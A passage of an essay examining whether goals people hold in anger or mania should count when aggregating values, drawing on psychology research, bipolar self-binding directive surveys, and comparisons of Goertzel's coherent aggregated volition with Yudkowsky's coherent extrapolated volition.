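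Anger might also change how much risk people will accept. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that angry people judged risks more optimistically and made riskier choices, while fearful people did the opposite. Angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) put 307 students into a neutral state or one of five emotions, including happiness. Students in the neutral state scored lowest on risk-taking. If preferences formed in anger are excluded because anger makes people bolder, the same reasoning may apply to preferences formed in happiness.

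Lerner and Keltner's result about optimism has held up better than their result about choices. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans, after referees had approved the plan. They found the predicted links between emotions and optimism about risk in general, but no support for the predicted links with a preference for taking risks. However, these three studies measured how prone people are to anger rather than making them angry. Lu and colleagues left the fourth study, which induced emotions, for a later laboratory study.

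In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay, Lerner and colleagues (2017) made people angry in three experiments with 248 participants. The participants pumped up balloons on a screen, earning five cents a pump but losing a balloon's earnings if it burst. Across the three experiments combined, anger increased risk-taking by an estimated 0.17 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.31 to 0.65, so there may be no overall effect. Among men the increase was 0.54 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen angry man would take more risk than a randomly chosen calm man about 65 per cent of the time. Among women the estimate was −0.21, which was not distinguishable from zero.

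The pooled analysis covers only these three small experiments, and their results conflicted. The first found an effect of anger and no difference between the sexes. The evidence on fear is much firmer. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute combined 136 results from 9,544 participants and found that fear goes with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk. The correlation was 0.22, equivalent to a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

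The balloon game also shows that a hot state can improve a decision. In the first experiment a balloon was equally likely to burst on any of 64 pumps, so someone who planned to stop after $k$ pumps could expect to earn

$$5k\left(1-\frac{k}{64}\right)$$

cents, which is highest when $k$ is 32. Taking more risk paid off on average in all three experiments, and angry men earned more than calm men. As Ferrer and colleagues point out, the result would reverse in a game that rewarded caution.

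None of these experiments included a next-day follow-up to find out whether people regretted the punishment or the gamble. So there is fair evidence that anger changes behaviour in some circumstances, but almost none on whether people later disown what they wanted while angry. Most of us can remember regretting a message we sent in anger, and probably also being glad that we finally got angry enough to complain.

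### Mania

Psychiatrists normally diagnose a manic episode only when a high or irritable mood and unusual energy have lasted at least a week, or when the person needs hospital care sooner. Many episodes last for weeks and some for months. The symptoms listed in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual include inflated self-esteem, a reduced need for sleep, racing thoughts, increased goal-directed activity, and reckless activities such as buying sprees and foolish investments.

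Inflated self-esteem is largely a matter of belief, while the other symptoms could come from new beliefs, new goals or more energy. The man who emptied his savings account to stage an opera may have loved opera for years, and mania may only have convinced him that he would fill the theatre. If so, anyone combining his goals with other people's should keep his love of opera and correct his belief about the audience. Or he may have cared about opera only during the episode, in which case mania changed his goals too. He would have spent the same money in both cases, so someone has to ask him why he did it.

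### Self-binding directives

The nearest thing to asking him is research on *self-binding directives*, statements people make when they are well, asking others to override what they want during a later episode of illness, which in practice is usually to refuse treatment. They are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens.

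Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list of 20,134 people in 2017. Of those who completed it, 932 reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. They were asked whether it was a good idea for a person to want an advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Seventy-seven per cent answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 10 per cent answered no, and 13 per cent were undecided.

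Gergel and colleagues then studied the reasons 565 of these people gave. In this group 82 per cent were in favour, a higher share than in the full survey, mainly because undecided people gave reasons less often. Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89 per cent) said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment or lowering the risk of suicide. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained under mental health law (36 per cent against 25 per cent), so their support doesn't come mainly from ignorance of what compulsion involves.

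Some supporters plainly disown goals as well as beliefs. One wrote of wanting to die when depressed and not wanting to otherwise. Another described becoming suicidal in every episode and wrote that each time "I am convinced they are my true desires", but still wanted everyone to follow the advance plan. The second answer is especially strong evidence because this person remembers how authentic the wish felt, expects it to feel that way again, and still rejects it. People who have been through several episodes may be better able than Nora to judge what they want in a hot state.

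Of the 65 people who opposed self-binding directives, about half raised practical problems, such as that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Forty per cent said their thinking when ill can be valid, and 40 per cent said overriding it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. Eight opponents nevertheless agreed that illness distorts thinking.

The survey has serious limits. The response rate was under 6 per cent, and people interested in advance planning were probably more likely to answer. Of those who gave reasons, 87 per cent were white British and 71 per cent were women. Most of them were presumably well at the time, so the survey itself mostly captured calm, considered views, and the empathy gap applies to its answers. The question was also about care plans, not about which goals should count. A woman may want doctors to override her refusal of medication and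 still want the paintings she planned while manic to count among her goals. Gergel and colleagues also put all reports of distorted thinking under one theme, although people may mean false beliefs, poor reasoning or goals they don't recognise as their own.

Several countries have laws on such statements. Since 2008, people in the Netherlands have been able to consent in advance to compulsory care, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). Swiss law on advance directives leaves more room for a change of mind. Doctors there need not follow a directive if they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's "free will or current wishes", according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.

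The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which covers England and Wales, received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Section 44 requires health bodies to help people make *advance choice documents*, stating their decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission and treatment. A document applies only when the person lacks the legal capacity to decide, so mania alone is not enough for it to apply. The section was not in force at Royal Assent. Rethink Mental Illness' *The Mental Health Act 2025* says the government will phase in the main terms over ten years, starting in 2027 at the earliest.

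A mental health trust in South London has begun offering these documents as part of routine care. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme and cites reviews in which such documents reduced detention rates by up to 25 per cent. That is a good reason to offer them, but detention rates don't show whether people later disown what they wanted when ill.

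### People who value what they want when manic

One opponent in the survey by Gergel and colleagues enjoys being manic and said these periods are happy and productive and "move my life on in important ways". They behave most destructively when severely depressed, and they doubted any psychiatrist would believe them about the mania. By their own account, their manic goals are good, and a rule that discarded those goals would make their life worse.

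Other opponents defended their right to decide without claiming that they decide well. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and added that being human includes a right to make bad decisions. Another thought it wrong to hold people to a plan they made for a hypothetical situation if they change their mind once the situation is real. Evidence that most people regret their manic decisions doesn't refute these objections, because they don't depend on the decisions being good.

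Of all 565 respondents, including supporters and undecided people, 38 (about 7 per cent) said that thinking during illness can be valid. A rule that discarded everyone's manic goals would override these people for the sake of the majority. Self-binding directives avoid that because they apply only to people who ask for them.

A person can also value mania and reject much of what they did during it. In her memoir *An Unquiet Mind* (1995), the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison, who has bipolar disorder, describes buying twelve snakebite kits during one manic episode and being left with ruinous debts. She also repeatedly stopped taking lithium, partly because she missed the highs. Looking back, she wrote that she would choose to have the illness if lithium was available and worked for her.

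A reflection filter can handle Jamison's case fairly well. If she calmly values something she began while manic, the filter keeps it because it is now one of her calm goals. The filter removes only what people want when manic and at no other time. This could still be a loss for someone whose best ideas come during episodes and take a few weeks to become settled plans, since a survey taken too early would miss them.

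Some desires are so powerful that people never judge them calmly. In *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Gough (2025) discusses people with anorexia who still endorse their desire to lose weight after long reflection and expert advice. When that desire conflicts with staying alive, some give up the desire to live. Gough argues that the desire to lose weight has become so dominant that it reshapes the person's other desires and their opinion of the desire itself. In cases like these, if a person doesn't disown a goal, that is weak evidence that it is really theirs.

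### Actions, beliefs and goals

The evidence is strongest for changes in how people act. People punish someone more when they are angry at that person, and reckless spending is common enough in mania for psychiatrists to use it in diagnosis. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore have reason to be careful about when they observe people. But this evidence doesn't yet justify discarding people's goals, because the man with the opera might act the same way if only his beliefs had changed and his goals had not.

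Beliefs change too. Anger seems to go with optimism about risk, and mania inflates confidence. Arousal is an exception, since the men in Berkeley still knew the risks. Harsanyi's remedy of correcting false beliefs would cover these changes in belief.

There is less evidence that goals themselves change, and it comes mainly from studies of arousal and people's accounts of severe mood episodes. The people who have said they disown those goals have mostly been ill, and even then the survey questions were about treatment. The case for leaving out what people want in a hot state is therefore strongest for someone who has been through several episodes and has asked others to disregard what they want during them. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test for ordinary rage, the more familiar of Goertzel's two examples. Researchers could record what people like Nora want on the evening they are wronged,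 show them the record a week later, and ask which parts they would still want to count. Because of the empathy gap, researchers would also need to ask them again the next time they were angry.

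## How much reflection do the proposals ask for?

Goertzel's filter accepts whatever goals Nora has when she is calm, even if she has never thought about them. Showing her a record of her angry wishes and asking which should count would require more reflection. Other proposals would have her think first, or would try to work out what she would want after thinking for far longer than anyone can. They appear below in rough order of how much reflection they require.

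| Method | Whose goals count | What happens to Nora's wish to ruin her rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling calm moments | Nora on an ordinary morning | It drops out if she no longer has it by then |
| Asking people to reflect first | Nora after a discussion or a course | It depends on what she says afterwards |
| Correcting false beliefs | Nora with the facts about the rumour | It may turn into a wish about her landlord, if he started it |
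| Reflective equilibrium | Nora once her principles and judgments fit together | It goes, unless she gives up a principle to keep it |
| Full idealization | Nora with all the information and unlimited time to think | Nobody can say with confidence |

Sampling calm moments and asking people to reflect are both *weak reflection*, because they use goals that Nora actually has. *Strong reflection* uses the goals she would have if she knew more, thought for longer, or changed in ways she would like to change. Correcting beliefs is weak reflection if someone tells Nora about her landlord and asks what she wants now, and strong reflection if a computer predicts her answer without telling her anything. The difference matters because Nora can object to a conclusion only if she hears it.

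The order is only rough, since a persuasive teacher could change Nora's goals more than a fact about her landlord would. Reflective equilibrium can also end in different sets of beliefs. Suppose Nora calmly believes that a punishment should never be much worse than the offence, that losing a house is much worse than being the victim of a rumour, and that her rival deserves to lose his house. She can't consistently hold all three beliefs, but dropping any one would resolve the conflict, and the procedure doesn't specify which one to drop.

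In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel describes seeing something similar in experiments with PLN, a software system for reasoning with probabilities. When PLN repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one at a time, it sometimes ended up very far from the original set, even when a consistent set was close by. He says this isn't exactly what Yudkowsky's proposal would do, but it is still a reason to doubt that people who make their views consistent step by step will stay near their starting point.

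### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

The best-known proposal for strong reflection in AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so there is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition". To *extrapolate* Fred's volition, an AI would change a detailed model of his mind in certain ways and predict what the changed Fred would want.

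Yudkowsky's definition has eight clauses. Four describe changes to people, two limit which results the AI may use, and two let people's wishes alter the procedure.

- *Knew more.* If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B.
- *Thought faster.* Someone trying to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. Yudkowsky includes thinking more cleverly here.
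- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Everyone has traits they would change if they could, and the AI asks what they would want after changing them.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People develop by dealing with one another, so the AI should not model each of them alone in "a padded cell".
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* If people could still develop in several directions, the AI leaves their options open and waits for them to decide.
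- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* The AI looks for strong agreement without strong opposition. This is not a simple majority vote, since a minor, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Before asking what Fred wants, the AI asks which of his desires he would want it to take into account.
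- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

Because of the last clause, CEV is a way to start rather than a plan for the future. If people turned out to want a quite different arrangement, that arrangement would replace CEV.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an AI alignment website, groups the changes to an individual into more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. One of its examples resembles Nora's case. You may want revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations could change your mind. The article acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. It also describes CEV as much too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI and suggests it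 as a target for a second one, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate dangers.

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far anyone can trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc. One, *spread*, is how unpredictable the result is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has some spread. Another, *muddle*, is how much your volition contradicts itself, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't.

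*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance, you would find the result incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

These measures would restrict what the AI makes happen more than what it prevents. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky says this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Before he finished the paper, he had second thoughts about such rules because they might make it too hard for people to replace the original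 procedure. He kept them as rules that people might choose later.

### Fred and Steve

In another example, Fred decides to murder a man called Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky then imagines looking inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to be free of hatred will keep growing even after he learns that such beings are a myth. His history shows that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred and that everything else he says about it is rationalization. With less hatred, he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

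Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation, though he suspects that people would call it short if they could routinely modify themselves. Fred's regret would then seem as ordinary as his regret at choosing the wrong box.

This argument doesn't depend on whether Fred is calm. A reflection filter would also exclude his wish if he had it only in a rage, but it would do so because of his state of mind. If he hates Steve calmly, the filter keeps the wish, while CEV still excludes it.

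Suppose instead that Fred has wanted to kill Steve only when enraged, but he admires vengeance, has no wish to hate less, and would approve of the murder after years of careful thought. The filter excludes this wish, but Fred's extrapolated volition includes it. The AI still doesn't act on the wish, because it conflicts with other people's volitions, starting with Steve's.

### Fred and Susie

Goertzel quotes the story of Fred and Steve and rewrites it with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred decides to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. But he believes sex appeal is never an appropriate reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. His real reason is that Susie reminds him of his mother. If he felt less of this unconscious attraction, he would reject the marriage and be disgusted with his earlier self. By Yudkowsky's reasoning,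 Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie.

Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that drew such conclusions about him, imposed them on him, and told him they were what he really wanted. He says Fred's volition, in the ordinary sense of the word, is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

The two arguments have the same form, so anyone who accepts the one about Steve and rejects the one about Susie must be relying on something else, probably the belief that murder is terrible and that marrying someone who resembles your mother is harmless. That belief is an excellent reason to stop the murder for Steve's sake, but it doesn't show what Fred wants.

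Yudkowsky could reply that CEV would probably leave the wedding alone, because he hoped it would choose a few background rules for everyone instead of managing individual lives. This limits the harm CEV could do to Fred, but it doesn't settle whether Fred wants to marry Susie. A method that combines people's goals still has to decide what to record as his goal.

Goertzel also doubts that there is a single future Fred to consult. Fred could develop in many ways, depending on what happens to him and on small, chaotic changes in his mind. Someone has to choose how to average these future Freds, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Suppose seven in ten of the future Freds who stay in his village would still marry Susie, but only two in ten of those who leave would. If he is equally likely to stay or leave and all his future selves count equally, 45 per cent would still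 marry her. If the AI gives half as much weight to those who leave, because today's Fred would find them harder to understand, the figure rises to 53 per cent. Yudkowsky's AI would register the disagreement as spread and could leave the question open, but it would need weights like these to measure the spread.

Goertzel's third complaint is that CEV would skip the process of growing up and give people a world based on its predicted result. Goertzel says part of being Fred is realising on his own that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If a superintelligence works this out for him and arranges his world accordingly, Fred loses that experience. CAV would instead follow people's goals as they change, so Goertzel accepts that it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side.

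I find no way around the problem that other people may pay for Fred's education. 

If Fred marries the wrong person, much of the harm falls on him, but if he kills Steve, Steve will be dead before Fred learns anything. Yudkowsky shares some of Goertzel's concern. He thinks CEV should give humanity emergency first aid without deciding its future, and that the AI should not argue with people, because they need to invent their own philosophies.

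Yudkowsky is stricter about what people may do to one another. He says that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should treat that as final, although Yudkowsky allows for exceptions such as parents and children. By this standard, a friend who stops Fred from killing Steve should describe this as protecting Steve, not as carrying out Fred's wishes.

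Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But people would design and run any survey of goals in the near future, so his rule for friends seems right for them. It would let them tell Nora about her landlord and record her new answer, but not much more.

### Advice from a perfect self

Philosophers discussed improved selves long before anyone thought of building them into an AI. A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author traces the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. It compares CEV with *ideal advisor theories*, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue. These theories use that version's advice rather than its own desires because its needs differ from yours. For example, if you want to see a film, it makes sense to look up the times, but a version of you that already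 knew them would have no desire to look.

Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of full-information theories by two intuitions. One is that a person's good must be linked to what motivates that person. The other is that the motivations we would have if fully informed are better than our current ones. Full-information theories combine the two, but in Nora's case they can conflict. The more an AI improves her, the better informed her wishes become, but the less they may have to do with what she cares about now.

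In 2005, David Enoch asked why we should improve a person's desires at all if her desires are what make things good for her. In his example, it makes sense to check a watch's battery because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to fix. He and other critics suspect that philosophers idealize desires to get answers they already believe.

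Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. In a careful test of ice creams, for example, people cleanse their palates between flavours and make sure toothpaste isn't affecting the first taste. The organisers needn't know beforehand which flavour anyone will prefer. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a method whose results are so hard to predict.

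This is a good defence of informing people. It may also support waiting until they are calm, if anger stops them from seeing what an outcome would be like. But it doesn't obviously support removing Fred's hatred. If Fred already knows exactly what killing Steve would involve, removing his hatred would change how he judges that outcome without helping him understand it better.

### Conflicting ideal selves

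Sobel had earlier called the demand for full information unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). One of his objections is that people's outlooks change, so each person has many ideal selves. A fully informed Nora aged 30 might advise her to expand the bakery, while a fully informed Nora aged 60 might advise her to sell it. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way of comparing how much each cares.

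The post by crazy88 and a co-author proposes a parliament, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of Nora from different times and along different paths of development, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another. The parliament would produce a single answer, but someone has to choose its members and rules.

The rules can matter enormously, as Arbital shows for a parliament that represents a whole population. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's original version, in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 99 per cent of members would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, and the other 1 per cent would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. For an ordinary member, the expected value of failure is

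$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01,$$

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent can therefore demand almost everything in return for not doing harm.

Sobel also objects that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may prevent you from judging another fairly. An ideal adviser would have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and at the end remember them all. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. The adviser might also become so used to perfection that Nora's real life looked the way life with severe brain damage might look to us, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

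The members of a parliament don't need amnesia, because each lives only one life. But then no member can compare all the lives, and the post concedes that the objection about being better off dead may still apply.

In *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, the writer gwern replies that Sobel requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, a test that any moral theory would fail in some imaginable case. Gwern also cites Stephen Campbell, who argues that rough comparisons are acceptable because we manage with them in ordinary life, such as when we choose between flavours of ice cream.

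Rough answers may well be enough for CEV. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, ideal advisor theories try to define what is good for a person, whereas CEV only has to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy what the person values. But accepting some error doesn't help to choose between Nora at 30 and Nora at 60 when they disagree and neither is mistaken.

### Why listen to the adviser?

Even if Nora had only one ideal self, she might see no reason to obey it. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin's (1995) review illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal self, acting as her adviser, must empathise with her friends to understand how they feel. But if she has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone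 who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. She argues that fully appreciating a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness takes two different kinds of person. Anyone who could do both would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for either life. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a being is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible.

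Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments affect only theories that require people to know everything about their options. Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions are close to Goertzel's filter with some facts added, though Rosati is a critic of strong reflection.

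Beaulieu (1997) defends full information by counting people's ideals among their motivations. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to an adviser with more empathy. This reply works well for her and for Fred, who wants to stop hating, but it doesn't help with people who are content as they are.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel on what may be a deeper problem, that full information removes limits that play a fundamental part in how we come to value things. Nora may love her bakery partly because she has only one working life and has put twenty years of it into this shop. An adviser who remembered a thousand careers might find it hard to share that attachment.

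*Against utilitarianism* also reports Loeb's more practical doubts. Learning enough would take lifetimes, but if we require only the science of a person's own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she lives. Gwern answers that a sufficiently powerful system wouldn't have human limits. But the fewer human limits the adviser has, the harder it is to explain why Nora should care what it wants.

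### Who chooses the procedure?

Philosophers sympathetic to idealization have also found it hard to say how anyone should choose the procedure. If the present Nora chooses it, her choice isn't scrutinized as her other preferences are, although she may be just as confused about how to reflect as about anything else. If an improved Nora chooses it, someone must first decide how to improve her, which is circular. The improved Nora's approval of how she was changed isn't enough either, because a cult could change her into someone who is grateful to it.

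Yudkowsky tries to avoid the circle by moving in steps. He asks which definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then asks that wiser self the same question, keeping track of the growing distance from your present self. He starts with knowledge and speed of thought because you can't usefully ask which definition of a made-up word, "flongy", you would choose if you were flongier. He compares the process to climbing a mountain, with your present self as the foothills.

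But the first steps of reflection may determine where it leads. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love may end up with different values from someone who reads them afterwards, and the order in which people consider moral cases can affect their judgments. Perhaps these differences disappear after enough reflection. If they don't, one can still look for whatever most of a person's possible selves agree on. Nora's possible selves might disagree about nearly everything else but agree that she shouldn't spend her life trying to ruin a rival baker.

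Idealization can also encourage passivity, because it treats a decision as something to look up. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to become a more forgiving person. Learning that a perfectly informed Nora would forgive her rival doesn't make the decision for her. If she learned that her ideal self would be cruel, she could refuse to follow it. Yudkowsky similarly warned that people who always consult their volitions may one day have no other way of answering questions. Nora could solve much of the problem by treating her ideal self as one adviser among many. But if an AI acts on its prediction of what her ideal self would choose before she has decided, she can't reject the advice.

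### Idealizing other people in our own image

When people work out what others would want if those others were wiser, they will be tempted to conclude that the others would agree with them. Most of us think our own values are roughly right, so we expect wiser people to share them. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. He thinks they would advise him to extrapolate everybody far enough for them all to see the truth of Islam. He and the programmers could agree on the method because they expect different results from it. Yudkowsky hopes it would find "the light in the heart of humanity".

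Arbital describes this as an advantage. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let an experiment decide, especially before anyone has the answer. Unlike the result of an experiment, though, the result of extrapolation depends a good deal on how the programmers define "wiser". If they can see the result, they can keep changing the definition until they like the answer. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which would give them $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future. If the first attempt fails, he says, they should rethink the whole strategy before trying again.

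One protection is to follow each person's *meta-preferences*, which are their preferences about their own preferences, including how others should idealize them. Yudkowsky's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" has this purpose. An AI could disregard Fred's hatred because Fred wants it to, whatever the programmers think of hatred. Some people with bipolar disorder ask doctors to follow an earlier plan during an episode, while others want their manic goals to count. Both groups are expressing meta-preferences, and this rule would give both what they ask for.

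Few people, though, have a settled view on how others should idealize them. Hardly anyone has considered whether they would prefer the conclusions they would reach after a year of thought or after a thousand. Meta-preferences can also conflict or change with mood. Nora, for example, may want her anger to guide her while she is angry. Some people would rather never learn that a cherished belief is false. Organisers would have to choose a default for anyone who has no clear answer, and that default could easily reflect the organisers' own values.

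### Would reflection make people agree?

CEV depends on people's improved wishes agreeing, at least on important matters. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, some on poor reasoning, and some on impulses people would rather not have. He also suggests that love combines better than hatred. In Belfast, Catholics who hate Protestants and Protestants who hate Catholics want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both love everyone.

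The point about facts is partly convincing. If Nora and her rival's friends learn that her landlord started the rumour, they may have nothing left to argue about. But if her rival did start it, and they disagree about how much punishment a lie deserves, further facts may not help. The point about love does not account for shared hatreds. If fifty people in a town hate the same baker, their wishes reinforce each other.

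Yudkowsky doesn't assume that people will agree. He considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, and that the other 80 per cent would allow terrible things that didn't affect them. He thinks most people probably do want to be better, but he calls his grounds for this "worthless reasoning", and nobody can run the full procedure to check.

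According to Arbital, an AI should leave alone any subject on which people's volitions fail to agree, such as pizza toppings. Arbital also proposes a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish. The extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the AI project would vote on the result for all of humanity. If they voted against it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volitions rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. So the plan can still exclude parts of people after full idealization, and this exclusion is closer to Harsanyi's exclusion of malice than to Goertzel's exclusion of rage.

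### What weak reflection avoids and gives up

Weak reflection avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to choose between Nora at 30 and Nora at 60, or explain why she should obey a stranger with a perfect memory, because the calm Nora already exists and can say which goals on her list are wrong. The organisers still have to decide what counts as calm, which gives them some room to favour their own values, but much less than if they also had to decide what counts as wise.

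The drawback is that calm doesn't correct the mistakes and vices of people or of whole societies. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky points out how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and many people who supported that rule were calm about it.

Telling people the relevant facts while they are calm and then asking again what they want would correct some of these errors without anyone having to predict their wishes. Nora could hear about her landlord and say for herself who owes her an apology. This approach would help much less with a person who knows the facts, has thought them over, and still wants something terrible.

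## Can a reflective frame of mind be defined so that it can be measured?

Suppose the organisers of a survey want to count only reflective goals, and they reach Nora at midnight, when she is calmer but not yet calm. They have to decide whether to use her answers, and *Coherent Aggregated Volition* gives no rule for this.

Reflectiveness can't be seen directly, so the organisers need a test based on something they can observe. The test needs a threshold, because people calm down by degrees. The organisers also have to apply it without judging whether Nora's goals are good. If they call her unreflective because she wants to ruin a man, they have banned a kind of goal while appearing to measure a state of mind.

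### Four people to try the tests on

Walter has been severely depressed for eight months. He is calm and polite, and he wants the council to spend nothing on his care, because he expects to be dead within a year and thinks that would be for the best.

The man who emptied his savings account to stage an opera is now five weeks into his manic episode. He has a budget, a cast list and a lease on a theatre.

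Irene's brother died in a warehouse fire after the owner locked the emergency exits to prevent theft. She has been angry about it nearly every day for four years, and she wants the owner to go to prison.

Gerard calmly believes that parents who leave his church should lose their children. He has thought about the suffering this would cause and considers it worthwhile.

Goertzel clearly means to leave out the opera man's manic goals, but he doesn't discuss anyone like the other three. Most people would probably want Irene's goal to count and feel uneasy about Walter's. Gerard's goal is dreadful, but a filter on states of mind isn't meant to keep out malice, so accepting his goal isn't a fault in itself. However, a test that accepts his goal and rejects Irene's would be hard to defend.

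### Low arousal

Psychologists use *arousal* to mean how activated a person is, from drowsy to frantic. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, as Ariely and Loewenstein did. Researchers can also measure heart rate or skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active.

Self-ratings work only if people know what state they are in. In *Manic temporality*, Martin, Gergel and Owen (2018) interviewed 12 people who were acutely manic. All remembered earlier episodes, and many could describe the warning signs in detail. One had experienced episodes for 35 years and always knew when another was coming. Yet all 12 denied that they were currently manic. Self-ratings may also be least accurate for the people they most need to identify, since *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* found that people with more severe manic symptoms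 had less insight into their illness.

Physical measurements don't depend on people's insight into their own state of mind, but they also pick up states other than the ones that worry Goertzel. Nora's heart rate goes up when she is furious, but also when she climbs the stairs, drinks coffee or hears that her sister is pregnant. Resting measurements also differ from person to person, so researchers would have to compare each person with their own baseline. Someone would still have to decide how far above the baseline is too far.

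The organisers must also decide when to measure. Irene's pulse is normal while she does her accounts and rises when she talks about her brother. If the organisers measure it while she states her goal, which is the obvious time, she may fail because she cares about what she is saying, while Walter and Gerard would both pass.

### A waiting period

Another approach is to record a goal, wait, and count it only if the person still has it. This doesn't require measuring anyone's mood, and it would exclude Nora's wish to see the man bankrupt, because she would no longer have it the next morning.

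The best evidence on waiting comes from American gun laws, some of which make buyers wait several days before taking a gun home. The Brady Act of 1993 imposed a five-day wait for handguns, as Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025) recounts, and 23 states and the District of Columbia already had waiting periods the year before. The federal wait ended in 1998, but some states kept or introduced their own. Researchers can therefore compare suicide rates in places with and without a wait, before and after the law changed.

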